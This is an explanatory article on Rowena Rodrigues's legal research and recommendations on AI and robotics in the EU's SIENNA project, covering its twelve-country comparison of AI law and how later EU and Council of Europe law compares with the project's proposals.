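# Rowena Rodrigues's work on AI and robotics law and ethics in the EU's SIENNA project

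## What was SIENNA, and what was Rodrigues's part in it?

SIENNA was a European research project on the ethical, legal and human rights questions raised by three fields of technology: human genomics, human enhancement, and artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics. It ran from 1 October 2017 to 31 March 2021. Its full title in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, is "Stakeholder-informed ethics for new technologies with high socio-economic and human rights impact". Rowena Rodrigues, a legal researcher at the British company Trilateral Research, led the project's legal work on AI and robotics and, with colleagues, wrote its recommendations to lawmakers in that field.

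Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding programme for 2014 to 2020, funded SIENNA as a "coordination and support action", a type of grant that pays for studies, networking and policy advice more than for new science. According to CORDIS, the EU paid the full budget of €3,996,787.50. *Sustainability plan* (Rodrigues, Rességuier and colleagues, 2021) places SIENNA in a cluster of seven EU projects on research ethics. The most closely related of these was SHERPA, a project on AI and big data, and several organisations worked on both. Part of SIENNA's ethics guidance for AI continued work that SHERPA had begun, which matters for credit.

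Philip Brey, professor of philosophy of technology at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, coordinated the project, with Trilateral Research as deputy coordinator. *The consortium's methodological handbook* (Rodrigues, Broadhead and colleagues, 2018) lists eleven core partners and two associates. Besides Twente and Trilateral, the partners that led parts of the work were Uppsala University in Sweden, the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Poland, and EUREC, a network of research ethics committees with its office in Germany. The other core partners were universities in Spain, Greece, France, Brazil, China and South Africa. The associates were Chuo University in Japan and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. In the sustainability plan, Rodrigues and colleagues list the consortium's shortage of scientists, engineers and companies as one of its weaknesses.

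According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the partners had promised the Commission that they would develop an ethical framework for each field. They would then turn these frameworks into guidelines for research ethics committees (the panels that review research proposals), codes of conduct and other tools for researchers, and proposals for revising existing ethical frameworks and laws. They had also promised to generalise their methods so that others could apply them to technologies the project had not covered. Rodrigues worked mostly on the proposals for changing the law.

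### How the work was ordered

The partners followed much the same steps in each field. They reviewed the state of the technology, analysed the law and ethics, sought the public's views, and then wrote proposals. Uppsala led on genomics and Twente on human enhancement, while Twente and Trilateral shared AI and robotics, which the early project papers call "human-machine interaction". The handbook allots 43 person-months to each field and more, 47, to communication and dissemination, as one might expect for a support action.

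SIENNA's opening review of AI and robotics, published in spring 2018, surveyed present and expected applications and their likely social and economic effects (SIENNA, 2018). The partners then split much of the research by country. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ethics and governance AI and robotics* (2021), each partner wrote three national reports, one on existing law, one on codes of ethics, and one on academic writing and news coverage. A core team combined them. The legal reports fed into SIENNA's *Analysis of the legal and human rights requirements for AI and robotics*, which covers international law, EU law and twelve countries. It is also called D4.2, where "D" stands for deliverable, a numbered report that the project had to submit to the Commission under its grant. For SIENNA's *Survey of REC approaches and codes for AI and robotics* (2018), the partners also sent members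 of research ethics committees (RECs) one online questionnaire about all three fields.

SIENNA (2019) then published its ethical analysis, a broad study of AI and robotics, in August 2019. The handbook's method starts with the technology in general, then moves to specific products and then to particular uses. For face recognition, one would look at the technique itself, then at a camera system that includes it, then at police using that system at a demonstration. The method also depends on foresight, a disciplined attempt to work out which applications are coming. In an interview for CORDIS's *Placing ethics at the heart of emerging technologies*, Brey gave its time horizon as about twenty years.

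The partners hired the polling firm Kantar Public to find out what the public thought. Kantar surveyed some 11,000 people by telephone in eleven countries, seven in the EU and one each in North America, South America, Africa and Asia. It also ran citizen panels in France, Germany, Greece, Poland and Spain, where members of the public discussed the technologies for a whole day. A discussion of that length gives some idea of why people hold their views.

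The proposals came last. SIENNA delivered its ethical framework, *An Ethical framework for the development and use of AI and robotics* (Brey, Jansen and colleagues, 2020), in April 2020. *Recommendations for the enhancement of the existing legal frameworks* (D5.6; Siemaszko, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) followed at the end of July with legal proposals for all three fields. The practical ethics guidance for AI, in *Multi-stakeholder Strategy and Practical Tools for Ethical AI and Robotics* (Rességuier, Brey and colleagues, 2021), arrived only in February 2021. The stated purpose of the legal proposals was to create conditions in which SIENNA's ethical proposals would work best, so one might expect them to have come after the ethics guidance. The lawyers had the April framework to work from, but they finished seven months before the practical guidance.

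### The lawyers' vocabulary

The terms "hard law", "soft law" and "self-regulation" recur throughout the legal work. In the handbook, Rodrigues and colleagues define hard law as authoritative rules backed by coercive force or, between states, as binding commitments entered into voluntarily. They define soft law as non-binding texts from bodies that make law, such as resolutions, recommendations and guidelines. People often use the term more broadly, for any rules that can't be enforced. The handbook classes a company's own code of ethics as self-regulation rather than hard or soft law, because a private body wrote it.

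A human rights impact assessment is a structured check of how a system may affect people's rights, made before or during its use. The handbook also has a simpler tool, the human rights matrix, which is a table of established rights against selected technologies. Lawyers can use it to map which technologies may affect which rights.

Ethics washing means professing ethical commitments to avoid, delay or weaken binding rules. Any project that writes ethics guidelines can be suspected of aiding it, and Siemaszko and colleagues discuss this risk in an introductory chapter on how law and ethics relate. They treat the choice between law and ethics as a practical one for the regulator, who has other tools besides commands and penalties. Worry about ethics washing explains why the lawyers took care to say what ethics could do and what needed law, though it wasn't the reason for their legal proposals,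 which the grant had called for from the start.

### Results in genomics and human enhancement

The main result in genomics was a proposed international code of conduct for sharing genetic data. According to Segerdahl (2022), who edits the Ethics Blog at Uppsala's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, it contains ten ethical principles and 23 articles of good practice in seven areas, including data storage, compelled disclosure, and the handling of data from low- and middle-income countries. Hansson and Fenet-Chantereau (2020) set out the broader framework for the field in *Proposal for an ethical framework for the assessment of genomics technologies*. Human enhancement, which means improving human performance beyond the typical range, had no ethics guidelines when the project began, according to Brey. He and Yasemin Erden, also a philosopher at Twente, wrote some. One of the values at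 stake is equality, which Erden illustrates in the University of Twente's *Technologies to improve human performance raise ethical concerns* (2022) with doping in sport, where users gain an unfair advantage over those who abstain. SIENNA's *Methods for promoting ethics for human enhancement* (2021) included the guidelines and a proposal for an international expert body on the subject. A shorter SIENNA brief for policymakers called for a European body instead. Erden and Brey (2021) then adapted the material into guidance for research projects in *Ethical guidance for research with a potential for human enhancement*, and the Commission took up the proposals on enhancement for the ethics review of Horizon Europe, the funding programme that followed Horizon 2020.

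### Who did what

Judging by the reports' title pages, which are the best evidence of who did what, Rodrigues worked mainly on the legal side. She led the analysis of AI and robotics law, D4.2, whose lead authors came from Trilateral and the Helsinki Foundation. SIENNA credits 24 other researchers at twelve institutions, so other people did much of the work behind the comparison of countries. Rodrigues was the lead contributor to the British country study, Rodrigues (2019), in *Law, AI and robotics*. The Helsinki Foundation did the equivalent legal study for enhancement, SIENNA's *Analysis of the legal and human rights requirements for Human Enhancement Technologies* (2019).

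Rodrigues led the chapter on AI and robotics in D5.6, SIENNA's report on legal recommendations. Her Trilateral colleagues Nicole Santiago and Anaïs Rességuier also worked on the chapter. The title page doesn't show who drafted which paragraph, so the chapter is best treated as the work of that small team with Rodrigues in charge. Konrad Siemaszko of the Helsinki Foundation was the lead contributor to the whole report and led the work on human enhancement, while Santa Slokenberga of Uppsala led the genomics chapter. Roger Brownsword, a scholar of law and technology at King's College London, was among the outside reviewers.

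The three chapters make different legal recommendations. The genomics chapter calls for a new treaty on human genetics and genomics as an urgent priority for the United Nations, whereas the AI chapter gives a new human rights treaty low priority. The enhancement chapter recommends a step-by-step approach, with guidance on how existing international law applies, because the technologies are varied and the field has few institutions of its own. It also urges the EU to take the lead on protecting brain data. These differences reflect judgements about how ready each field was for new law, so a recommendation from one chapter can't be assumed to apply to another field.

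Rodrigues is also the first-named author of the methods handbook, though Trilateral's part was largely to assemble it and keep it up to date. Brey led the section on ethical analysis, and Zuzanna Warso of the Helsinki Foundation led the one on legal and human rights research, to which Rodrigues contributed. Near the end of the project, Siemaszko, Kalisz and colleagues generalised the legal methods for use on other technologies. For that work, Rodrigues wrote the evaluation of the methods used for AI and robotics, so she was assessing an analysis she had led. She was also first-named lead author of the sustainability plan, a report on how to keep the project's results in use after the grant ended.

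Rodrigues had a supporting part in the ethics guidance. Brey led the ethical framework for AI, which lists her as a "commentator". Rességuier, Brey, Brandt Dainow and Anna Drozdzewska led the practical guidance of 2021, including its method for building ethics into the design of AI systems, and Rodrigues and Siemaszko reviewed it. She did co-write the 2019 ethical analysis and the survey of ethics committees. She also contributed to the general method for ethical assessment by Brey, King and colleagues (2021), and wrote a chapter of SIENNA's *General guidance for ethics in new emerging technology research* (2021) with Santiago and Rességuier.

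Rodrigues took part in the project's argument about what AI ethics should be through her journal articles, even though others led the guidance itself. CORDIS lists three of her articles on AI from the project. She wrote "Legal and human rights issues of AI" (2020) alone. The other two are about ethics, and she wrote them with Rességuier, who is listed first. They are "AI ethics should not remain toothless!" (2020) and "Ethics as attention to context" (2021), which shares its main title with one of the six guidance documents of 2021.

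The programme of the final conference, in March 2021, likewise lists Rodrigues as presenting the regulatory and policy recommendations on AI and robotics, while Brey, Dainow and Rességuier present the strategy and instruments for ethical guidance. It gives her post as Senior Research Manager at Trilateral Research. By October 2022 she was the company's Head of Innovation & Research Services, according to *Looking back, moving forward* (Rodrigues, 2022), her slides for a forum on digital ethics in research. Trilateral sold AI as well as advising on its regulation. The slides describe it as an "ethical AI company", founded in 2004 and with more than 120 staff, that builds AI for law enforcement, defence, health and public agencies.

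She stayed in this line of work after SIENNA ended. *Comparative Analysis of National Legal Case Studies* (Vinders, Howkins and colleagues, 2023) lists her as a co-author at Trilateral's British office. The report compares national laws on climate engineering, neurotechnologies and digital extended reality. It comes from TechEthos, a later EU project in which the SIENNA partners had planned for their methods of legal analysis to be used.

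## What did the comparison of twelve countries find?

D4.2, SIENNA's 2019 legal analysis, found that none of the twelve countries had made a major change to its constitutional or human rights law in direct response to AI or robotics. Siemaszko and colleagues restated this main result a year later in the project's legal recommendations. In Britain and the United States, at least, the researchers also found many older rules on equality, copyright, negligence and defective products that could apply to AI without mentioning it, though the two countries differed in how well those rules fitted.

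### How the comparison worked

The researchers studied Brazil, China, France, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Poland, South Africa, Spain, Sweden, the UK and the US. SIENNA's published record of D4.2 lists contributors from institutions in all twelve, which suggests that the partners studied the countries they worked in rather than choosing a representative set. Eight of the twelve, including the UK, were EU members in 2018. Those eight shared the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and EU rules on defective products, so similar answers from them are weaker evidence of agreement than they look.

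All the national researchers worked from the same questions: whether AI or robotics had led to changes in constitutional or human rights, whether lawmakers had passed or planned new legislation or set up new regulators, whether the highest courts had ruled on any human rights problem that the technology raised, and what was likely to come next. Rodrigues's first British draft, of June 2018, served as a test of these questions. The researchers then examined four issues: algorithmic bias and discrimination, intellectual property in works made by AI, a legal status for robots, and liability for damage. According to Rodrigues, the team chose these four for their potential effect on ethical values and human rights, and for their prominence in international policy debates and prevalence in policy and academic writing, though the last two criteria favour issues that were already well known.

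Her report on Britain used three methods from the project's handbook. In the doctrinal method, a lawyer reads statutes and judgments to work out the rules and how they apply. In the functional method, the lawyer starts with a practical problem, such as an injury caused by a robot, and compares how each legal system deals with it, whatever branch of law it uses. The third method is to study law in context, which means examining the social and political setting in which the rules operate. The functional method matters most for a comparison, because the relevant rule may not mention robots. When Rodrigues searched British case databases for robots, she found a domain name dispute over *Robot Wars*, a claim for damage to a *Robot Wars* set, and a patent dispute over robotic lawnmowers.

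*Report on adapting methods for legal analysis of emerging technologies* (Siemaszko, Kalisz and colleagues, 2021) merges Rodrigues's evaluation of these methods with her colleagues' evaluations for the other two fields, so her own verdict can't be separated from theirs. The evaluators judged the handbook's approach flexible enough for three very different fields, but it left the researchers a lot to decide, including how broadly to treat a field like AI, what makes a legal issue "key", and how to tell whether existing law is adequate.

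The lack of a test for adequacy is the most serious of these problems, since the study was supposed to find gaps. In their revised method, Siemaszko and colleagues warn that a law's failure to mention a technology doesn't amount to a gap. They advise lawyers to ask whether the existing rule still achieves its purpose. The rule may cover too little or too much, or it may cover the right things but go unenforced. This advice came two years after D4.2, so the gaps identified in the country reports are best read as each researcher's judgement, not as the results of a common test.

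### Bias and discrimination

British law looked fairly strong on paper. The Equality Act 2010 doesn't mention algorithms, but Rodrigues concluded that it covers them. It bans both direct discrimination and indirect discrimination, where a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage. Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects.

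Data protection law and equality law can work together. Rodrigues cites the barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters, who pointed out that people can use data protection law to get the personal data an organisation is processing about them. This may reveal a discriminatory data set, and they can then sue under the Equality Act. But, as Rodrigues observed, people can't exercise their rights over an automated decision they don't know about. In June 2018 the British government said that businesses could decide for themselves whether and how to tell consumers that they were using AI.

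Americans had much less legal protection against algorithmic discrimination than Britons, except in some areas covered by statute. According to Bavitz, Holland and Nishi (2018), in *Ethics and Governance of AI and Robotics*, the US Constitution gives no remedy for "disparate impact", which means harm to a group from a law or system that isn't explicitly biased against it. A claimant has to show intent, which may be impossible with an algorithm. They found better protection in credit and insurance scoring, where statutes restrict the use of characteristics such as race, though secrecy about how the scores worked still allowed arbitrary results. Their account is a little too bleak, because federal statutes on employment and housing also allowed claims for disparate impact.

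A later case supports Rodrigues's view that existing British law could apply to algorithms. The University of Birmingham's *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications* describes a Court of Appeal ruling against the police over their automated scanning of faces in public. The court found, without relying on an AI statute, that the scanning violated the right to privacy. It also found that the police had breached the public sector equality duty by not gathering enough evidence that the software didn't discriminate against women and ethnic minorities.

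### Works made by AI

Britain and the US differ on whether copyright covers a computer-generated work with no human author. Under Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of such a work is whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating it. American law requires a human author, so a work that AI makes by itself has no copyright.

The British rule may fail as AI systems make more of their own decisions, which is when it would matter most. Rodrigues quotes a warning from the law firm Clifford Chance that it will then become harder to say who made the arrangements for a given work. If nobody did, the work has no author and no copyright, the same result as in the United States.

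The two countries were closer on patents, as neither seemed to allow an AI system to be the inventor. British lawyers whom Rodrigues cites advised companies to settle the ownership of AI-related inventions by contract rather than leave it to the courts. For the US, Bavitz and colleagues mention a suggested workaround in which a person registers as the "discoverer" of what the computer invented.

The country studies date from 2018, before generative AI came into wide use, and their age shows most clearly in their treatment of copyright. The common question was who owns what AI produces. In the American report, Bavitz and colleagues give one short paragraph to whether developers may train AI on other people's work. They cite the legal scholar Ben Sobel, who argued that the practice was already common and that existing doctrine might not be able to protect creators while leaving room for innovation.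 Lawmakers have since turned to copyright. The law firm Bird & Bird lists no specific French regulation of AI beyond the EU's 2024 AI Act, but it does list a proposal to regulate AI through copyright law.

### Who pays for the damage

The British report describes one law written specifically for autonomous machines, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays first, so the victim doesn't have to find out which part of the system went wrong before getting any money. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer. The insurer is also liable to the person in the driving seat, whom ordinary compulsory insurance didn't cover. Insurers can exclude or limit their liability if someone altered the software in breach of the policy or didn't install a safety-critical update,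 depending on what the insured person knew.

For other robots, people in Britain had to rely on consumer law and the law of negligence, and Rodrigues notes that commentators sometimes called the area "legally grey". A claimant in negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, and that this caused the damage. In 2015 a patient died after robot-assisted heart surgery in Newcastle, and a key issue at the inquest was the lead surgeon's lack of training on the robot. Rodrigues thought this a clear case of negligence. Negligence would have been much harder to prove if everyone had been properly trained and the robot had still done something unexpected.

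Bavitz and colleagues expected American product liability law to cover most damage that robots of the time could cause. Under that law, manufacturers pay for defects in design, manufacture or warnings, and users pay for misuse. But they quote the law professor David Vladeck, who thought this would work only as long as the machine could be seen as the agent of some person or company. If a machine injures someone and no "principal" was directing it, there may be nobody to hold legally responsible.

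### Should a robot be a legal person?

One proposed answer is to hold the machine itself responsible. *Legal Personhood* gives the usual definition of legal persons as beings that hold rights or duties, or at least can hold rights, under some legal system. Companies are the familiar non-human example. Electronic personhood would give an autonomous system this kind of status.

Robots had no such status in Britain, the US or France. The question was most fundamental in France, where the law divides everything into persons, who have rights, and things, over which persons have rights. The French country report, from the university Sciences Po, treats the status of autonomous systems as a key question because it also affects copyright and liability. Only a few French experts supported personhood, and most saw no reason to change the division. It was still in place four years later, when *Robotics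 law* (Albaric and Juncker, 2022) described a fragmented but effective body of law that treats robots as machines or things.

Rodrigues's team advised the EU not to pursue electronic personhood for the time being, drawing much of their case from *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant. Bryson and colleagues treat legal personhood as a fiction that can be useful and that lawmakers could extend to machines, but they note that earlier fictions have sometimes led to abuse or incoherence. They worry most that unscrupulous people could hide behind an electronic person that violates someone's rights, as some already hide behind companies, and that courts might be unable to hold the humans who benefit accountable. They conclude that these accountability problems outweigh the moral interests that personhood for AI might protect, which they consider "highly precarious".

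Siemaszko and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who took a more moderate position. He would rule out full personhood for AI robots in the medium term, but wanted lawmakers to consider more limited forms of legal agency in contract and business law and test them through legal experiments. The team added its own reasons against personhood: it is a matter for national governments, not the EU, it is politically divisive, and it could reduce human responsibility for the harm that AI and robots cause.

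The best argument for electronic personhood is also about accountability. If Vladeck is right, some victims will have nobody to sue, and an electronic person with its own insurance would at least be a defendant that could pay. Company law may already allow something similar. The American law professor Shawn Bayern and his colleagues suggested that two British companies could form a limited liability partnership and agree to adopt an autonomous system's acts as the partnership's own. As far as they knew, nobody had tested the idea. If it works, autonomous systems would be able to act in law through company forms that nobody designed for them, even if lawmakers refuse to create a special status.

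Still, victims can get compensation without any of this. The British law on automated cars gives them someone to claim from and leaves companies and people answerable for the rest. An electronic person would own only what its makers gave it, so lawmakers would have to require insurance anyway, and personhood would then add little for the victim. This seems a good reason to reject full personhood as a solution to liability, but a weaker reason to reject the narrower legal forms that Pagallo wanted to test. If machines ever had interests that clearly deserved protection, the moral side of the balance that Bryson and colleagues struck would need reconsidering.

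### What "vulnerability" adds

Rodrigues had complained in her British report that the debate there focused too much on privacy and data protection. She wanted more attention to other rights, such as those to life, liberty and freedom of thought. *Legal and human rights issues of AI* (Rodrigues, 2020) was correspondingly broader and covered ten issues. Four match the country studies: bias, intellectual property, legal personhood and liability. The other six are algorithmic transparency, cybersecurity, decisions people cannot contest, harm to workers, privacy and data protection, and a lack of accountability.

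For each issue she set out the existing solutions and what remained to be done, according to Segerdahl, who summarised the article for Uppsala's Ethics Blog. She argued that the international human rights treaties are relevant to most of the ten issues, even though they don't mention AI. She then used the idea of vulnerability to connect the issues. Thinking about vulnerability means asking who is most exposed to harm and why, whereas a list of rights gives everyone the same entitlements. In Segerdahl's account, this helps people to reduce the harm, build resilience in vulnerable communities and deal with the root causes.

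Bias is one example. An algorithm might refuse someone a loan or a welfare benefit without explanation, and the person's rights look much the same in either case. A British claimant in 2018 could ask for the data, object to a fully automated decision, or sue for discrimination, but all of these remedies depend on the claimant taking action. A fairly well-off person who is refused a loan can try another bank, while someone who needs the benefit can't apply elsewhere, has to live on something during the dispute, and probably can't afford a lawyer. If the system learned from records of past discrimination, members of the groups that suffered it are also more likely to get a wrong decision. A lawmaker who had these people in mind would want protections that don't depend on a complaint, such as testing the system before anyone uses it.

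Krupiy (2020) took a similar approach in *A vulnerability analysis*, examining AI decisions about what people are entitled to, with particular attention to those who have historically faced disadvantage and discrimination. One danger of this approach is that vulnerability can become a list of groups, and such lists tend to grow. The list in SIENNA's recommendations includes children, the elderly, people with disabilities, minorities, welfare recipients and the inhabitants of poor countries, who together are probably most of the world's population. Asking what puts a person at risk in a particular situation, as in the case of the refused benefit, is probably more useful.

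Algorithmic discrimination is still a legal problem in 2026, despite the AI Act. Ljungholm (2026) argues that gaps in both Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act do the most harm to ethnic minorities, migrants and people with disabilities. Because the systems are opaque, the right to be heard becomes a formality, and the enforcement authorities lack both the training and the resources to check how complex algorithms work. The two main examples are SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, and a tool the British Home Office used to sort visa applications.

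## What did she recommend to lawmakers, and what has the law done since?

Rodrigues, Siemaszko and their colleagues made more than sixty recommendations to international bodies, the EU and national governments in the AI and robotics chapter of D5.6, SIENNA's legal report of July 2020. Each recommendation includes a specific action, the body best placed to take it, a priority and the likely obstacles. Priority 1 means action within twelve months, priority 2 within two years, priority 3 within three to five years, and priority 4 within five to ten.

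The team's main recommendation for the EU was a specific regulatory framework for AI and robotics products and services. They proposed that the European Commission be responsible for it and gave it priority 1. They worried that the framework might conflict with EU values or existing law, that the institutions might not agree on it, and that the technology might make it outdated while officials were still drafting it.

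These priorities were judgements made in June and July 2020. The team based the recommendations on D4.2, the citizen panels, comments from a webinar and a limited review of policy papers. They didn't have room to analyse each action in detail, and offered the tables as a starting point for further research.

### The most urgent actions

Four of the 29 EU actions got priority 1. Besides the regulatory framework, the team wanted the Commission to review how well companies that use AI and robots handle complaints. They also wanted the EU to commit to less technological surveillance, for example by banning or pausing biometric recognition that makes mass surveillance easier. The fourth urgent action was a ban on large-scale scoring of individuals with AI and, "by default", on AI-based racial profiling.

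"By default" leaves room for exceptions, and the team asked for strict controls wherever someone used racial profiling anyway. They went further at the international level, asking the UN General Assembly and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, to prohibit it outright.

The team recommended that national parliaments ban automated facial recognition in public places and review its existing use. It also wanted special protection for children, racial and religious minorities, political opponents and activists, but expected this to be difficult to secure because majority governments might have other priorities. It advised governments to favour transparent systems when buying AI and to check whether planned autonomous weapons would break international law.

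At the international level, ten of the 21 actions got priority 1. The team asked the UN committees that monitor human rights treaties to explain how those treaties apply to AI. It also called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and for states to give their national human rights institutions an explicit mandate over AI. The most unusual request was that patent applicants be required to affirm that their AI inventions don't violate fundamental human rights. The team's reason was that companies often use intellectual property to restrict access to information. It expected fierce opposition from industry and didn't know how the rule would apply to open-source software.

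A UN ban on autonomous weapons within a year was never likely, and the team listed the lack of global consensus and the long process among the obstacles. Priority 1 probably reflects how much an action mattered to them rather than how soon they thought it would happen.

### Why a new human rights treaty came last

The team gave a new human rights treaty for AI and robotics a low ranking, priority 4. Two of the obstacles, a lack of consensus and a long process, applied equally to the weapons ban, so they can't explain the low ranking on their own. The team also worried about adding to an already complicated set of human rights instruments, and thought states might agree more easily on a single issue, such as weapons, than on AI as a whole.

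Their main reason was that they thought a new framework was unnecessary. They believed existing human rights already covered AI, but that it was unclear how. UN committees can clarify this by revising their published interpretations, which doesn't require states to negotiate and ratify anything. Some of the people they consulted doubted that human rights instruments needed changing at all and saw more benefit in changing related laws on data protection and product liability.

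The Council of Europe wrote a treaty anyway and opened it for signature in September 2024, four years after D5.6. Rodrigues's team seems to have been too pessimistic about how long a treaty would take. The Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law binds only the states that ratify it, and leaves them considerable freedom over how to deal with private companies. It applies existing human rights to AI and doesn't create new ones, so its substance is close to what the team wanted, although they had hoped to achieve this without a treaty.

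### Would EU rules make Europe less competitive?

Members of the citizen panels, especially in Germany, worried that EU regulation could slow technological progress and make Europe less competitive if the rest of the world developed AI without similar rules. Participants in the project's webinar raised the same concern. Siemaszko and colleagues report the concern fairly but hardly answer it, and conclude that it "needs further deliberation".

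The team wanted rules flexible enough to suit different sectors and uses, and regulators who understood when not to regulate. In SIENNA's *Responsible AI and robotics* (2021), a policy brief for national governments, Trilateral likewise warned against "jumping the gun" on new regulation. But flexibility was hard to combine with the team's main request for one harmonised EU framework. As a webinar participant pointed out, AI's uses vary so much between sectors that a single framework is difficult to write.

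Competitiveness was still a concern in 2026, when the EU amended the AI Act before most of the rules for high-risk systems had taken effect. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and is also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lawmakers said they delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first harmonised standard for the Act only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

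The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and the amendment does little about it. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she notes the official language about protecting competitiveness but calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Nobody can yet measure how the high-risk rules affect European companies, because those rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, though some firms may have changed their plans in anticipation.

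### How the recommendations compare with the law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nine months after D5.6, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The first bans applied from February 2025 and most other rules from 2 August 2026. The Commission was due to begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, on that same date, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

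The team was partly right to fear that technology would overtake the framework. Parliament and the member states had to add a chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's draft. In 2026 they added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

The table compares eight of the EU recommendations with the law in December 2026.

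| Recommendation (priority) | Law in December 2026 | How close? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban large-scale scoring of individuals (1) | The AI Act bans harmful "social scoring"; credit scoring is legal but high-risk | Narrower |
| Ban or pause biometric recognition that enables mass surveillance (1) | The Act bans police use of real-time biometric identification in public, with exceptions | Narrower |
| Create or designate a European agency for AI (2) | The Commission has an AI Office; national authorities supervise many systems | Partial |
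| Use regulatory sandboxes, where firms test AI under supervision (2) | Each member state should have at least one running by 2 August 2027 | Close |
| Require record-keeping, information and auditing (2) | High-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs, from December 2027 for listed uses | Close, but only for high-risk AI |
| Clarify what counts as a "product" in liability law (2) | The revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software | Close |
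| Encourage human rights impact assessments (3) | Public bodies and some companies will have to assess the effect of high-risk AI on fundamental rights, from December 2027 | Stricter, but narrower |
| Set up a general compensation fund for damage by robots (3) | The EU has no such fund | Not adopted |

Whether the law fully or only partly matches a recommendation matters most for the bans. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary of the law, lists nine prohibited practices and doesn't name racial profiling among them, though two of the bans cover part of it. The first prohibits using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics, such as race, so a profiling system that works from someone's address or name could fall outside it. The second prohibits predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a particular person will commit a crime, so a system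 that also uses facts about the person's conduct may be legal.

Rodrigues's team asked national parliaments to ban automated facial recognition in public places altogether, but the Act allows wide exceptions. Police may still use the technology to identify people in real time when looking for missing persons or for suspects in certain serious crimes, subject to safeguards. They may also use it to search recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk rather than prohibited.

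The AI Office does some of the work of the agency the team recommended, but it's part of the Commission. It alone supervises general-purpose models, and under the 2026 amendment it also supervises most systems built on such a model by the same company or group that made the model. The Commission received similar powers over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Lawmakers left most other systems to national authorities and told the Commission to give the Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

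Many industrial robots count in law as machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary, explains that the amendment takes machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. Instead, the Commission has to write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. The team had wanted the EU to fill gaps in its product safety laws, and doing so through the machinery regulation fits their preference for rules suited to each sector.

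The AI Act has no equivalent to the urgent review of companies' complaints handling. People can complain to a public authority that monitors the market, but the Act doesn't require the Commission to check how companies handle the complaints they receive. The Act also has no direct counterpart to the EU registry of defective algorithms and robots, a priority 3 item. It does create a public database of high-risk systems, but companies use it to register the systems they put on the market, not to record defects.

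### Liability after the withdrawn directive

Since D5.6, the EU has adopted a revised Product Liability Directive. It was adopted in October 2024 and will apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by faulty software will be able to claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Rodrigues's team had similarly asked that developers be required to disclose their algorithms' design parameters and information about their data sets after an accident.

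The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't help a person whom a recruitment algorithm wrongly rejects. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in such cases. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend mainly on national law, which D5.6 had recommended that parliaments revise within three to five years.

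The general compensation fund would have paid victims whose damage no insurance covered. Trilateral repeated the proposal in *Enhancing EU legal frameworks for AI & robotics* (2020), SIENNA's policy brief for EU institutions. The revised directive lets member states use or create national schemes for victims who can't find anyone liable and able to pay, but doesn't require them to. This leaves a gap for some victims, though perhaps a small one while most robots have an identifiable manufacturer. Trilateral also repeated the advice against electronic personhood, which the EU hasn't introduced.

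### Did the recommendations influence the law?

A law may resemble an earlier recommendation without having been influenced by it, and here many bodies had asked for the same things. The European Parliament had raised the ideas of an AI agency and a compensation fund in a 2017 resolution on robotics. The Commission's expert group on AI called for a ban on mass scoring in 2019. The Commission suggested a regulatory framework in a White Paper in February 2020, five months before D5.6.

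Rodrigues's team used these institutions' papers in drawing up the EU recommendations, so some of the resemblance is probably due to SIENNA's report repeating the institutions' own ideas. The team acknowledged that EU bodies were already considering the urgent actions to some extent.

The consortium did try to reach lawmakers directly. In the sustainability plan, Rodrigues and colleagues list seven responses to public consultations between May and November 2020. Trilateral led five of them:

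- to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, on an ethical framework for AI (jointly with SHERPA)
- to the Commission, on its early plans for an AI law
- to a French ethics committee, on chatbots
- to UNICEF, on AI and children
- to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, on children's rights online

The Helsinki Foundation led the response to the White Paper, and Twente led the one to UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency.

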